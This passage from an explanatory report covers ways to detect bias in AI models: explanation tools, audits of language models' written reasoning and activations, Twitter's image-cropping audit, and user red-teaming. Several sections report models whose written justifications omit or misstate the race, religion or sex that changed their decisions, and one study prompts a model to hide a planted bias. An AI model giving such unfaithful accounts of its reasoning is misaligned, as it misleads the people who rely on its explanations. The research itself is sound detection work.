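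Two-thirds of the participants found faults, but most focused on pictures the model had misclassified. Until the researchers prompted them, they didn't consider that correct predictions might also hide a fault. People could miss bias in a hiring model in the same way, because a model that reproduces its employer's past bias would match the recorded decisions and so appear correct.

Explanations can make people more confident without improving their decisions. In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2024) tested this with three professional fraud analysts at an online retailer. The analysts reviewed real past transactions with either a fraud score alone or a score and an explanation. The researchers measured the share of possible revenue lost through wrong decisions, giving more weight to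 large transactions and costly errors.

| What analysts saw | Revenue lost | Average time per decision |
|---|---|---|
| Transaction data only | 9.5% | 79 seconds |
| Data and fraud score | 8.9% | 51 seconds |
| Data, score and SHAP | 9.7% | 67 seconds |
| Data, score and LIME | 11.6% | 58 seconds |
| Data, score and randomly chosen features | 9.0% | 56 seconds |

None of the explanation methods significantly changed the losses compared with the score alone. SHAP significantly slowed the analysts down. Yet the share of decisions the analysts said they were sure of was more than 10 percentage points higher with real explanations than with the score alone. A developer who asks colleagues whether explanations are helpful could therefore get a misleading answer.

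In an earlier experiment with the same analysts, explanations improved accuracy, but half of the transactions were fraudulent, compared with 15% in practice, and every error counted equally. The newer experiment was more realistic but still had only three analysts, who saw the different displays in a fixed order. They were judging transactions rather than looking for faults in the model, so the study is only indirect evidence about bias testing.

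### When the protected attribute is in plain view

People seem to be better at finding bias when a protected attribute appears among the inputs. Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025), in *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, ran experiments with 818 people, most of whom had little or no knowledge of machine learning. Most participants saw explanations of a loan model that used five inputs, including sex, and approved 24% of men and 1.4% of women in a test set. Each participant saw seven decisions explained in one format, and the main comparison covered formats from five tools, including LIME and SHAP.

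Participants who understood the explanations better trusted the model less. The correlation was modest (−0.28), and nearly all of it seemed to arise because these participants noticed more bias. To test cause and effect, Kaufman and colleagues then changed one thing at a time. The table shows the size of each change in standard deviations.

| Change | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Adding explicit numbers to a chart | +0.22 | −0.26 |
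| Replacing the model with a fairer one | −0.33 | +0.44 |
| Using a more complex display for the same biased model | −0.27 | +0.20 |

The first two results are encouraging, because people became more suspicious when they had clearer information and less suspicious when the model was fairer. But the third shows that a chart's design can hide bias. A company could make a biased model look more trustworthy by choosing a more complicated display, even without meaning to mislead anyone.

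Participants also had strong hints. Sex was one of only five inputs, and one comparison showed a man and a woman who were otherwise identical but received different recommendations. After each decision, participants answered a question about whether the model included potentially discriminatory factors. Some thought even the fairer model was discriminatory simply because sex and age were inputs. The experiments therefore show that people can react to visible evidence of bias, but they don't show that people would discover a proxy.

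Self-interest affected their judgement too. Participants saw much less bias when they expected the model to approve a loan for them, or when they agreed that it should refuse them one.

A more recent study also told people how biased the model was. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) asked 48 non-experts to make parole decisions. The researchers assigned the same criminal histories to Black and white parole candidates, and to men and women, so differences in the records could not explain differences in the decisions. Participants decided alone, with an AI recommendation, and with a recommendation plus a chart of the AI's supposed ethnic bias.

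Participants' decisions showed less sex and ethnic bias with the chart than when they decided alone. The improvement over the recommendation without a chart was only marginal. The researchers generated the bias figures at random, so participants had no real fault to discover. The study suggests that stating bias clearly may help people make fairer decisions, but someone has to measure the bias first.

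### Confirming a suspicion and discovering a fault

In these studies, explanations worked best when people already had a good idea of what to look for. Participants who had been warned rejected spurious models when using TCAV, which tests a concept someone has named. Kaufman and colleagues gave participants questions that directed them to discrimination. The methods Wang and colleagues used to flag biased decisions about hate speech started from a list of identity words.

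To discover an unsuspected signal with feature attributions, a developer must examine an input that contains it, explain the output it affects, and recognise that the model shouldn't be using it. Suppose a hiring model marks down graduates of a women's college, and 1% of CVs mention that college. If the developer reads explanations for 50 randomly chosen CVs, there is a 60% chance (0.99^50) that none of them mentions the college. Even if one does, the developer may assume that the model is using the college as a measure of the quality of the applicant's education. A developer who already suspects bias against the college's graduates can select every CV that mentions the college and avoid both problems.

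People do sometimes discover problems they did not expect. Some of Balayn and colleagues' participants looked through a list of features a model used across many pictures and noticed "water" or "branch", which were odd reasons to recognise a bird. Similarly, Ribeiro and colleagues describe a model that used the word "Posting" to identify messages about atheism. In both cases the signal was common, easy to name and plainly irrelevant. Many proxies are harder to spot because they look relevant. For example, an employer might have good reasons to consider an applicant's college or career break.

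Once the developer has a specific suspicion, a paired test is often better evidence than an explanation. Adebayo and colleagues tested whether models relied on the tag by adding it to pictures and counting how many predictions changed. The result was clear, whereas the attributions often highlighted the tag in models that ignored it. Explanations are more useful for choosing what to test, or when the developer can't easily change the suspected feature without changing much else.

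### Whether better tools or training would help

Better interfaces might solve some of these problems. Balayn and colleagues let participants move between individual pictures, lists of common features and summaries of errors, and they found an average of 3.5 faults for which they could also suggest a fix. But the study had no comparison group without explanations, so it doesn't show how much the tool contributed. Participants with little experience of image models often didn't know where to start.

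Making a chart easier to read may not change people's decisions. Kaur and colleagues found that people read GAM charts more accurately than SHAP charts, but were about equally willing to deploy the model with either. Jalali and colleagues found that participants became better at predicting a model's decisions when they also saw explanations of its mistakes and of counterfactual cases. Counterfactuals that change sex or likely proxies for it could help with bias testing by showing people possibilities they might not have considered.

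Training might also help. In Kaur and colleagues' survey, people with more experience of machine learning read the charts more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model. But one participant with four years' experience saw "no red flags" in the rearranged charts, and the survey doesn't prove that a training course would have the same effect as experience. In Balayn and colleagues' study, experienced people generally found more faults, but three of them found fewer than two faults, partly because they didn't want to examine the model's features.

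Concept-level methods gave the best results among people who had been warned, but TCAV still requires the developer to suggest the right concept. ACE is meant to find concepts automatically by dividing pictures into segments and grouping similar ones. When Adebayo and colleagues tested the segmentation step, it isolated the hospital tag in only 25% of pictures and didn't work for the stripes or the blur.

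Newer software can search for suspicious features before a person looks at any explanations. *UNMASK* (2026) describes a method for text classifiers that takes a feature associated with a label and examines cases that have the feature but for which the label is wrong. Suppose a model tends to associate the word "Muslim" with toxic comments. It labels 60 of 400 harmless comments containing the word as toxic (15%), compared with 20 of 400 harmless comments without it (5%). The difference has a z-statistic of 4.7, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The software keeps the feature and then tests whether changing the text changes the prediction.

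This approach could give developers the specific suspicion that unwarned participants lacked. However, its first step relies on the recorded labels. If moderators wrongly marked many harmless comments about Muslims as toxic, those comments would drop out of the comparison, and the software could miss some of the bias the model learned from them.

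## Written reasoning and internal activations of language models

Many language models write out reasoning steps before they answer. A developer could read these steps for signs that race or religion had affected a decision, which would be much less work than running thousands of paired tests. The steps might also reveal the influence of attributes that nobody had thought to vary in those tests. But this method works only if whatever changed the decision appears in the written steps.

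### Neutral reasons for biased decisions

In their hiring experiment with realistic prompts, Karvonen and Marks checked whether models referred to race or gender in their justifications. They examined the cases in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash had significant gaps in interview rates between groups. A keyword search and a review by GPT-4o both found no such references.

These were brief justifications that the prompt had asked for. Developers train reasoning models to work through a problem at length, so their written reasoning might reveal more. Karvonen and Marks tested Claude 4 Sonnet with reasoning on, in a setting where it favoured Black candidates and women by 10 to 11 points. For 63 CVs, the decision changed when only the signal of race or sex changed, yet the reasoning never mentioned either. Karvonen and Marks suggest that written reasoning is more reliable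 on hard problems, where the model needs the steps to reach an answer. By contrast, most CVs offer plausible reasons for either decision.

In *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?*, Rajwal, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how closely bias in a model's reasoning tracks bias in its answers. They gave five small models multiple-choice questions designed to provoke stereotypes. In one of their examples, two people of different races visit a restaurant that blows up, and the model is asked who did it. Unless the text identifies the culprit, the right answer is that there is not enough information. A larger model judged whether each piece of reasoning was biased.

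The correlation between biased reasoning and biased answers was below 0.6 for all 11 kinds of bias. For age, nationality and social class it was about 0.3 to 0.56, so the reasoning was only a partial sign of biased answers. Rajwal and colleagues counted every wrong answer as biased, even one that went against the stereotype. Labelling errors like this usually weaken a correlation, so the true correlation may be stronger.

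A model's written reasoning is sometimes openly biased. *MIRAGE* (2026) tested six models for bias against Muslims, using prompts such as an unfinished story about a Muslim man who enters a shop with a backpack. In 34.2% of the cases where reasoning led to a stereotyped answer, at least one step cited a supposed statistical fact about Muslims. Such reasoning is good evidence of bias, but neutral reasoning is much weaker evidence that a model is unbiased.

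### Reasoning can change the decision

Asking a model to explain itself can also affect how it treats people. In *Does Thinking Help Fairness?*, Pan, Daly and colleagues (2026) ran three models with and without written reasoning. The models predicted people's income, reoffending or failure to pay a credit card bill from pairs of records that differed only in sex or race. Across 41,404 pairs, the share given different decisions rose from 1.7% without reasoning to 8.6% with it. Reasoning removed the difference in 620 pairs and created one in 3,508.

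The gaps between groups changed much less. Across nine combinations of model and task, reasoning widened the gap in four, narrowed it in four and left it about the same in one, and no gap changed by more than 3.5 points. Many of the new flips therefore probably cancelled each other out.

Pan and colleagues used settings that prevented random word choice, so chance differences between runs can't explain the flips. But the longer a chain of reasoning is, the more likely any small change to the prompt, even an irrelevant one, is to alter the result, so some flips may reflect general instability rather than a response to sex or race. In one of their examples, though, the reasoning was plainly biased by gender. A developer should test a model with reasoning switched on if people will use it that way.

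### A search for unverbalized bias

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, combined paired tests with a check of the written reasoning. They looked for unverbalized biases, which are attributes that change a model's decisions but that it doesn't cite as reasons. Their software also proposes the attributes, so the developer doesn't need to choose them in advance. It works as follows:

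1. It sorts the inputs, such as loan applications, into 10 clusters of similar texts and picks three from each.
2. A language model reads these 30 inputs and lists attributes that might influence a biased person. It doesn't see any of the tested model's answers.
3. Another model writes two versions of each input, one with the attribute and one without it or with its opposite. A judge model rates up to 100 pairs for each attribute, and the software drops the attribute if more than a quarter of them contain other changes that could matter.
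4. The tested model answers the original inputs. The software drops any attribute that the model cites as a reason in more than 30% of its answers.
5. The tested model answers about 200 pairs for each remaining attribute. At each later stage the software doubles the number of inputs it samples. It discards an attribute if the model cites it in more than 30% of the flipped decisions, or if there is less than a 1% chance that the result will become significant.
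6. The software reports the attributes for which significantly more decisions flipped in one direction than the other, according to McNemar's test.

With a Bonferroni correction for 50 attributes, each must reach a significance level of 0.001. Checking the results at every stage creates extra chances for a false alarm. The software therefore uses a stricter threshold in the early stages:

threshold = 2 × [1 − Φ(z ÷ √t)]

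Here t is the share of the inputs used so far, Φ gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value, and z is 3.29 for a final threshold of 0.001. Halfway through, z ÷ √t is 4.65 and the threshold is about 3 in a million. It rises to 0.001 once the software has used all the inputs. Stopping early when the evidence is already strong, or is very unlikely to become strong enough, saves about a third of the computation.

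### What the search found

Arcuschin and colleagues tested seven models from 2025 on 1,336 CVs, 2,500 loan applications and 1,500 university applications. The models were Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 3 27B, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1, Grok 4.1 Fast, QwQ-32B and Claude Sonnet 4. They found 52 unverbalized biases, some of which involved different versions of the same attribute. The biases changed acceptance rates by 1.5 to 6 percentage points, 3.4 on average. The table shows six of them.

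| Task and model | Who had the advantage | Gap | How often the model cited the attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans, Claude Sonnet 4 | ethnic minorities | 6.0 points | 1.7% |
| Loans, Claude Sonnet 4 | religious minorities | 3.7 points | 12.4% |
| Loans, Gemma 3 27B | people who wrote formally | 4.4 points | 2.4% |
| Loans, Gemma 3 12B | people who wrote fluent English | 3.5 points | 1.0% |
| University, Gemini 2.5 Flash | women | 4.3 points | 10.9% |
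| Hiring, QwQ-32B | Spanish speakers | 4.0 points | 11.8% |

In one example of the religious bias, Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one loan application and approved another that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Its reasoning, which never cited religion, treated the applicant's debt as insurmountable in the rejected application and minor in the approved one, although the figures were identical.

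Another pair of applications described a janitor who earned $156,564 a year. When the application called him Caucasian, the model wrote that the income was suspiciously high for a janitor and raised the possibility of fraud. When it called him African American, the model wrote that the income was a strength. Someone who read only one of these explanations would probably find it reasonable.

All the gender biases favoured women, and all the racial and ethnic biases favoured minorities. Arcuschin and colleagues suggest that training meant to prevent discrimination may have overcorrected, but they didn't test this.

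Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" descriptively and leave it to others to judge whether a shift in decisions is unfair. A preference for Spanish speakers could reflect the value of a second language or ethnic bias. To investigate, they added fluency in Spanish, French, German or Mandarin to 200 CVs and tested four models. Spanish raised interview rates by 3.5 to 5 percentage points. French and German had little consistent effect, and Mandarin raised the rate substantially in only one model. This suggests an ethnic element, but none of the results remained significant after correction.

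### Weak points of the search

The search discards biases that appear in a model's written reasoning, even if they are large. In a follow-up test on hiring, fluent English raised a candidate's chances by 21.5 points, but it didn't count as an unverbalized bias because it was cited in 79% of the model's written reasoning.

For the same reason, a model with few unverbalized biases may be no fairer than one with many. Grok 4.1 Fast had the fewest, partly because it often discussed applicants' backgrounds. It mentioned one race-related attribute in 67.5% of its answers about university applicants, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. The software can count a remark that ethnicity is "irrelevant to financial underwriting" as citing ethnicity. A developer therefore also needs the ordinary results of the paired tests, including those for attributes the model mentions.

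The search also misses any attribute that nobody proposes, and it drops any that the software can't vary without changing something else. In hiring, it dropped 167 of 257 proposed attributes for that reason. These included older age and the prestige of a candidate's university, both of which could matter a great deal to real applicants. When the model rewrote CVs to make candidates seem older, it also changed their experience, and when it changed the university's prestige, it often changed the type of degree too.

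Small effects are hard to detect with such strict thresholds. With 1,000 to 2,000 pairs, the search has an 80% chance of finding a gap of about 4 or 5 points. Most of the gaps it found were smaller, so it probably missed others of similar size. Arcuschin and colleagues describe their estimates as lower bounds. However, strict thresholds can exaggerate the effects that pass, because a small effect is more likely to pass when chance makes it look larger.

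About a third of the 52 biases had 95% confidence intervals that included zero, which seems to contradict their statistical significance. This is probably because Arcuschin and colleagues calculated the intervals with a formula for two separate groups, which ignores the pairing in the data and overstates the uncertainty.

To check whether the search finds real biases, the researchers planted some in Gemma 3 27B by instructing it to approve or reject loans according to a particular attribute. In 40 cases they told the model to hide this, and in another 40 to state it openly. The search found 34 of the hidden biases and correctly discarded all 40 open ones. In the six it missed, the software wrongly classified the model as having cited the attribute. These results are encouraging, but the planted instructions were absolute, so the test shows little about how well the search finds a gap as small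 as 3 points.

The software also has to distinguish citing an attribute from just mentioning it. The model used for this in the main experiments matched labels that two of the researchers assigned by hand to 100 examples 84% of the time. It can also miss indirect references, such as a reason that cites a trait associated with a group instead of the group itself.

Reasoning models were no more likely than standard models to mention these biases. Arcuschin and colleagues compared QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, with a standard model built from the same base. In the loan task, each had three unverbalized biases and cited about 97% of the attributes that had a significant effect. Many of these attributes were probably ordinary financial factors, so the figure doesn't show that the models cited race or sex as often.

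### Finding and editing a direction for race

Written reasoning is part of a model's output. A developer with full access can also look at the model's activations, which are the lists of numbers its layers calculate for each piece of text. If these numbers differ consistently between texts about Black people and texts about white people, the difference forms a direction in the activations that carries information about race.

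Karvonen and Marks found such directions using short, artificial decision scenarios that signalled people's race and sex. For each layer, they calculated the mean activations for the two groups, r₁ and r₂. They then calculated the direction:

d = (r₁ − r₂) ÷ (σ + 0.0001)

u = d ÷ |d|

σ contains the standard deviation of each number in the list. Dividing by it stops the most variable numbers from dominating, and the 0.0001 prevents division by zero. The second line scales the direction to a length of 1.

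To find how far any activation lies along u, they multiplied the matching numbers in the two lists and added the results, which is the operation written as a dot below. The midpoint between the two groups is:

b = ½ × (r₁ · u + r₂ · u)

They then replaced every activation v with an edited version:

v′ = v − (v · u − b) × u

The edit moves the activation to the midpoint along the direction and leaves everything else unchanged. Suppose each activation had only two numbers, both with a standard deviation of 1, and the group means were (3, 4) and (0, 0). The direction is then (0.6, 0.8) and the midpoint is 2.5. Two versions of a CV that differ only in the applicant's name have activations of (5, 2.5) and (2, −1.5), which lie at 5 and 0 along the direction. The edit changes both activations to (3.5, 0.5), so the model can no longer distinguish the two versions.

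Real activations contain thousands of numbers, and two versions of a CV can still differ in ways the edit doesn't affect. Karvonen and Marks edited the directions for race and sex together, at every layer and for every piece of text.

They tested the edit on four models in the realistic hiring settings, where the racial gap had been as high as 11 points. Afterwards, the gaps were typically under 1 point and always under 2.5. The same edit also narrowed the gap between candidates linked to different colleges.

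### Why the edit is evidence of cause

Finding information about race in a model's activations doesn't prove that the model uses it. To test this, researchers can edit the direction in the activations that carries the information, while leaving the CV unchanged. If the gap between racial groups then shrinks, that direction probably helped to cause it. The reasoning is similar to that of a paired test, but the change is inside the model.

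The edit could also shrink the gap by damaging the model, for instance by making it accept nearly everyone. Karvonen and Marks found little sign of this. In settings that had no bias before the edit, the average acceptance rate changed by at most 1.8 points. Scores on a broad test of knowledge fell by less than half a point for two models, and by 1.1 and 3.7 points for the other two. A cruder edit, which set the position along the direction to zero instead of the midpoint, left the two Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers.

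The edit doesn't show exactly what the direction represents. Names can suggest social class as well as race, so a direction based partly on names may represent both. The edit also doesn't show how the information affects the decision, or whether the model uses other signals that remain. To study age or disability, a developer would need new examples and new directions.

This method requires reading and changing the model's internal activations while it runs. A model's developer can do this, and so can anyone who downloads an open model. An employer who sends CVs to a commercial model over the internet usually can't. Karvonen and Marks could therefore test the edit only on open models.

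### Looking for bias that decisions don't reveal

Researchers have also used activations to look for signs of bias in models that pass paired tests. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, tested Gemma 3 12B on 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in the applicant's name. The model approved 27.27% of applications with white names and 27.13% of those with Black names. The decisions differed in only 22 pairs, 12 favouring the white name and 10 the Black name.

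Yet the average difference between the activations for Black and white names grew steadily through the model and nearly disappeared in the final layer. Tripathy and Buckmann then took 32 approved applications with white names and pushed their activations in the direction associated with Black names. At the strongest setting, doing this in some of the middle layers turned almost all the approvals into rejections. Pushing rejected applications with Black names in the opposite direction reversed far fewer decisions. But in a second model, Qwen2.5 14B, approvals of applications with Black names were the easiest decisions to reverse.

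These results show that a racial signal in the activations can affect decisions, but not that it normally does. The strongest push was 40 times the average difference between the groups. That difference was about 1% of the size of the activations, so the push was about 40% of their size. Ordinary applications may never cause such a large change.

As a control, Tripathy and Buckmann repeated the test with directions based on two sets of names from the same racial group. These directions reversed far fewer decisions, which suggests that the original effect wasn't just a response to any change of name. But they were also much smaller, so multiplying them by 40 changed the model's activations less. A control that changed the activations by the same amount as the original test would be more convincing.

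Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, looked for a stereotype instead of race itself. They found a direction for expertise in a model's activations by comparing sentences such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years" with sentences from a beginner. Pushing Gemma 2 2B's activations in this direction raised the share of candidates it would hire from 50% to 75%, and pushing them the other way lowered it to 25%.

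Fuentes and Mueller then measured whether a user's personal details moved the activations along this direction when the user asked a work-related question. Income did, and it also changed how complex the models' answers were. They describe differences by race and gender too, but according to the caption of their main chart, these weren't significant. In a hiring test, they found no significant gaps in hiring rates between groups.

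The direction may not represent expertise in every model. In Llama 3 8B, rejected candidates often scored higher on it than accepted ones. A group difference along a direction like this is a reason to run more paired tests, particularly on borderline cases and with realistic prompts. If those tests also find no gap, the internal difference alone is weak evidence that the model will treat people unequally.

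### Tracing a bias to its source

Internal evidence can also help explain a bias that tests have already found. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) tested 29 models on hiring for 177 occupations. Models trained to follow instructions were 13% more likely to choose women than men with the same qualifications, 8% more likely to choose Black candidates than white ones, and 6% less likely to choose disabled candidates than candidates without a disability.

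After training a language model to predict text, developers train it further to follow instructions and avoid harmful answers. Wang, Shen and Thaler compared ten models before and after this later training. The advantages for women and Black candidates grew about fivefold, and the disadvantage for disabled candidates about two and a half times. This supports Arcuschin and colleagues' suggestion that later training explains the direction of the biases they found.

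But the early models barely responded to candidates' qualifications either, and the weight given to qualifications later grew three- to fivefold. Bias may therefore have increased partly because the models began responding to the applications at all.

To see where the difference arose, Wang, Shen and Thaler measured how much each attribute contributed to the hiring decision at every layer of the model Olmo 3. By the final layer, later training had shifted the contributions of being a woman and being Black in the candidate's favour, and that of disability slightly against. The safety examples in the model's training data mentioned disability less often than gender or race, and were less likely to argue for disabled people's equality. This is a plausible cause, but confirming it would require retraining the model with more examples that argue for disabled people's equality.

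A developer may also want to know which words in an application trigger a bias. One tool for this is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations into many features, ideally with one meaning each. *Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (2025) used such features to study biases linked to race and gender. The features that contributed most responded to formal, academic and technical language rather than directly to race or gender, and switching them off reduced the bias by 6% to 34%.

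This comes closer to discovering an unexpected proxy, although the researchers still had to start with race and gender. The tool doesn't always work, and when Tripathy and Buckmann tried it on their mortgage model, they found no feature for race, perhaps because the information was spread across many features. When the tool does identify a feature such as formal language, the developer can rewrite applications to be more or less formal and check whether the decisions change. Arcuschin and colleagues did this for loans and found that both Gemma 3 models favoured formal writers.

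## How testing with diverse users is run

Paired tests miss attributes that nobody has thought to vary. One way to find them is a user audit, in which people who use a system, or are affected by it, search for harmful behaviour. Developers sometimes ask them to provoke that behaviour, which is called red-teaming. The best-known user audit began when Twitter users, without being asked, found bias in a tool the company had already tested.

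### Twitter's image-cropping tool

From 2018, Twitter (now X) cropped the photos in people's feeds using a machine-learning model trained on recordings of where people look in a picture. The model scored each part of a photo for how likely it was to attract attention, and the software centred the crop on the highest-scoring point.

Twitter's *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come* (2020) describes how staff tested the model before release. They put two faces from different groups into one image, in random order, and recorded which face contained the highest score. They ran 200 trials for each of four pairs: white and Black, white and Indian, white and Asian, and male and female. They found no racial or gender bias.

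In September 2020, PhD student Colin Madland posted a picture on Twitter of himself and a Black colleague, and the preview showed only Madland. Some other users then ran their own tests, posting tall images with Barack Obama at one end and the white senator Mitch McConnell at the other. The crop showed McConnell whichever end he was at. PetaPixel's *Twitter’s Photo Cropping Algorithm Draws Heat for Possible Racial Bias* (2020) reports that one user checked other explanations and found that swapping the colours of the men's ties made no difference, but inverting the colours of the whole image did.

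Twitter then ran a much larger test. In *Image Cropping on Twitter* (2021), Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra ran 10,000 trials for each pair of groups, using photos of celebrities. An unbiased model would choose each group 50% of the time. The table shows the results from Twitter's *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021).

| Groups compared | Group chosen more often | Share of trials |
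|---|---|---|
| Women and men | women | 58% |
| White and Black people | white people | 54% |
| White and Black women | white women | 57% |
| White and Black men | white men | 52% |

The first test may have been too small. With 200 trials, a model has to choose one group about 57% of the time for the result to be statistically significant. A test of that size would detect the gap only about 20% of the time if the true rate is 54%, and about 60% of the time if it is 58%.

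Shen, DeVos and colleagues (2021) explain this differently in *Everyday Algorithm Auditing*, saying that people used the tool in ways Twitter's staff had not anticipated. But the staff had also put two faces in one image, so the size of the test probably mattered at least as much.

The racial gap also depended on how Yee and colleagues combined the photos. When they scored each photo separately instead of joining two together, the model favoured Black men over white men, and its preference for white women shrank. Its preference for women over men hardly changed. The racial gap may have changed because most of the celebrity photos had dark backgrounds, against which lighter skin stands out. A Twitter user who ran 92 trials on white backgrounds had found that the model chose Black faces more often. A few striking pictures could therefore have misled people about the size or even the direction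 of the bias.

Yee and colleagues checked 100 photos of each sex, and the results did not support some users' complaint that the tool cropped photos to show women's bodies instead of their faces. No more than three photos per group were cropped away from the head, and those crops usually centred on something like the number on a sports shirt.

Users also objected that they could not choose how their own pictures appeared. Comparisons between groups cannot measure this lack of choice, and equalising the selection rates would not have solved it. Twitter concluded that people should decide this themselves, and in May 2021 it began showing standard-shaped photos in full.

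### What users noticed that the company had not

In July 2021 Twitter invited outsiders to look for further harms in the same model and gave them the model and the cropping code. Tech Brew's *Twitter just led the first-ever "bug bounty" for AI bias* (2021) puts the total prize money at $7,000. The term "bug bounty" comes from the rewards that companies offer for finding security flaws.

Twitter's *Sharing learnings from the first algorithmic bias bounty challenge* describes the winning entries. The first-placed entry altered faces and found that the model favoured slimmer, younger, more feminine and lighter-skinned versions. The second showed that the model rarely selected people with white hair in group photos. The third found that it favoured English over Arabic script in memes, and another prizewinner found that it favoured emoji with lighter skin. Twitter's original test had compared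 only race and sex, so a larger version of it would still have missed age, body shape and script.

Users can supply inputs that developers did not foresee, such as a meme in Arabic, and recognise harm that developers would overlook. Shen and colleagues cite a team that spent many months reducing gender and racial bias in image-captioning software. The team learned only after release that the software labelled mosques and synagogues as "churches". Someone who worships at a mosque would see the mistake immediately, but a developer might think the caption close enough.

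### From recruitment to a measured test

For a planned audit, developers need a procedure. Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *WeAudit*, designed one after watching 11 members of the public test an image generator and interviewing seven people who work on AI products. With recruitment added at the start and measurement at the end, a full audit has seven steps:

1. **Choose whom to recruit.** The developer lists the people the system will affect and decides how many testers to seek from each group.
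2. **Give access and examples.** Testers need a working version of the system and some examples of harmful output, with reasons. The examples should be varied, because some of the 11 people mostly copied the first few they saw. Most also didn't draw on their own lives until the researchers suggested it.
3. **Let people probe.** Testers try requests that matter to them, change a few words, and compare the results side by side.
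4. **Collect structured reports.** Each tester records what they saw, why it could be harmful, to whom, and what a better output would look like. All 11 people found it difficult to explain this without prompting.
5. **Have others check and discuss the reports.** Other people say whether they understand the harm, and add evidence or objections.
6. **Group the reports.** The developer combines reports of the same problem and sorts them by the group affected, which also shows what nobody has tried.
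7. **Turn reports into measured tests.** The developer checks how often the problem occurs and whether it affects one group more than another.

Suppose a tester reports that a hiring model gave a low score to a CV that mentioned a wheelchair basketball club. This is a single case, so the developer can then write several hundred pairs of CVs that differ only in whether the club plays wheelchair or ordinary basketball, and compare the model's decisions using McNemar's test. Yee and colleagues took a similar approach for Twitter, following up complaints about particular pictures with 10,000 trials for each pair of groups.

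### How many testers it takes

Suppose each tester has the same probability, p, of noticing a particular fault, and the testers work independently. All n testers miss it with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one of them finds it is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose an image generator makes a mistake in wedding clothes that only members of one community would recognise. They make up 5% of general testers, and each has a 0.2 chance of noticing it. A randomly chosen general tester has a 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01 chance, so 100 of them find the mistake with probability 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. Ten testers from that community find it with probability 1 − 0.8^10, or 89%, which would take about 220 general testers to match.

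In practice, the developer doesn't know beforehand which group could notice a fault. One solution is to recruit ten testers from each of ten groups. This gives an 89% chance of finding any such fault that one of the ten groups can recognise, although it may not help a group the developer left out. It also assumes that members of a group are more likely to notice faults that affect them.

Testers are not fully independent either, since they may all see the same examples. If those examples draw attention away from a fault and reduce p from 0.2 to 0.05, the ten community members have only a 40% chance of finding it. The testers' reports can give some idea of how many faults remain undiscovered. If most of the faults were each found by several testers working separately, as happened with some of the harms in Twitter's competition, the list may be fairly complete. If most were each found by only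 one tester, there are probably many more.

### IndieLabel: extending one person's judgement

A tester who tries one sentence at a time sees very little of what a system does. IndieLabel, which Michelle Lam and her colleagues built at Stanford, uses a few of a tester's judgements to predict how that person would judge a large collection of examples. They used it to audit Perspective API, software that newspapers and other publishers use to score comments for toxicity.

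Stanford HAI's *A DIY Approach to Algorithmic Audits* (2022) describes how an audit with IndieLabel works. The user rates about 20 comments on a five-point scale from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic". The comments cover the whole scale, with more near the border between toxic and acceptable. In about 30 seconds, IndieLabel trains a model to predict how that person would rate the rest of the collection. The user then chooses a topic, looks at comments where Perspective's ratings differ from the predicted ones, and writes a report for the developer. An audit of several topics takes about half an hour.

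Lam and her colleagues recruited 17 people without technical training. The participants found the same kinds of problems as earlier expert audits, and some new ones. For example, Perspective flagged too many comments about sensitive subjects such as race and sexual assault, and too many uses of slurs that the targeted communities have reclaimed.

The participants sometimes disagreed. Some objected to a slur for people with an intellectual disability only when it was used as an insult, while others thought it should never be used in their community. One setting cannot satisfy both groups, so the developer has to choose, and the audit at least makes that choice visible.

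The predicted ratings can be wrong because they are based on so few answers. An apparent disagreement with Perspective may be a mistake by the prediction model, so users need to read the comments themselves before reporting a problem.

### WeAudit: students testing an image generator

Deng and colleagues tried their procedure with 45 students at a US university, who tested Stable Diffusion, an open model that generates images from written prompts. After a ten-minute introduction, the students spent 40 minutes using the WeAudit website to look for harmful results. The site displayed the images from two prompts side by side, offered examples from expert audits, and showed which topics other students had reported. The students then had three weeks to discuss the reports online.

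Participants submitted 164 reports, about one for every five sets of prompts they tried. Comparing prompts seemed to help, as 74% of the reports involved more than one. One student saw nothing wrong with the images for "Pakistani people" until they compared them with the much higher-quality images for "Indian people". The student, who came from Pakistan, called this unfair to people like themselves.

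Students who looked at more examples reported more harms per prompt (a correlation of 0.77), though keener students may have done more of both. They also often submitted close variations on the examples. Of the 205 labels students gave for the affected group, 37% were race and 32% were gender. The website pointed out neglected topics, but nobody labelled a report with both education and disability, for example. An audit can therefore produce many reports and still cover only the most familiar kinds of bias.

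Deng and colleagues then paid 84 people online to check the reports. On average, 80% of the checkers said they could understand why the reporter found the output harmful. The most common reason for a low score was unclear writing. But in a few cases, most checkers did not understand the harm while everyone on the research team did. Deng and colleagues suspect that these reporters belonged to marginalised groups with few members among the checkers. A developer who kept only the reports that a majority understood would have discarded these reports.

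Ten people who evaluate AI products for a living reviewed the results and found them useful. Several paid particular attention to comments in which other students expressed surprise, partly because these suggested how the public might react. However, the reports concerned another company's model, so none of the reviewers had to decide whether to fix anything. The study also had no comparison group working without the website and no full list of the model's faults. It shows that students can find harms in 40 minutes, but it doesn't measure what share of the model's harms they found.

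### Dividing the work between people and AI

AI can take over some of these steps. Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, built a system in which AI suggests requests to try, points out possible failures in the replies, and drafts the report. The human auditor decides what to send, reads the replies, and gives the final verdict. Another program groups the finished reports for the company.

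The researchers tested it with 71 students, most of whom had never done red-teaming. The students looked for eight kinds of failure, including bias, in a shopping assistant the researchers had built on Google's Gemini 2.5. Each student worked for 12 minutes with AI help and 12 minutes without it, and about half had the help first.

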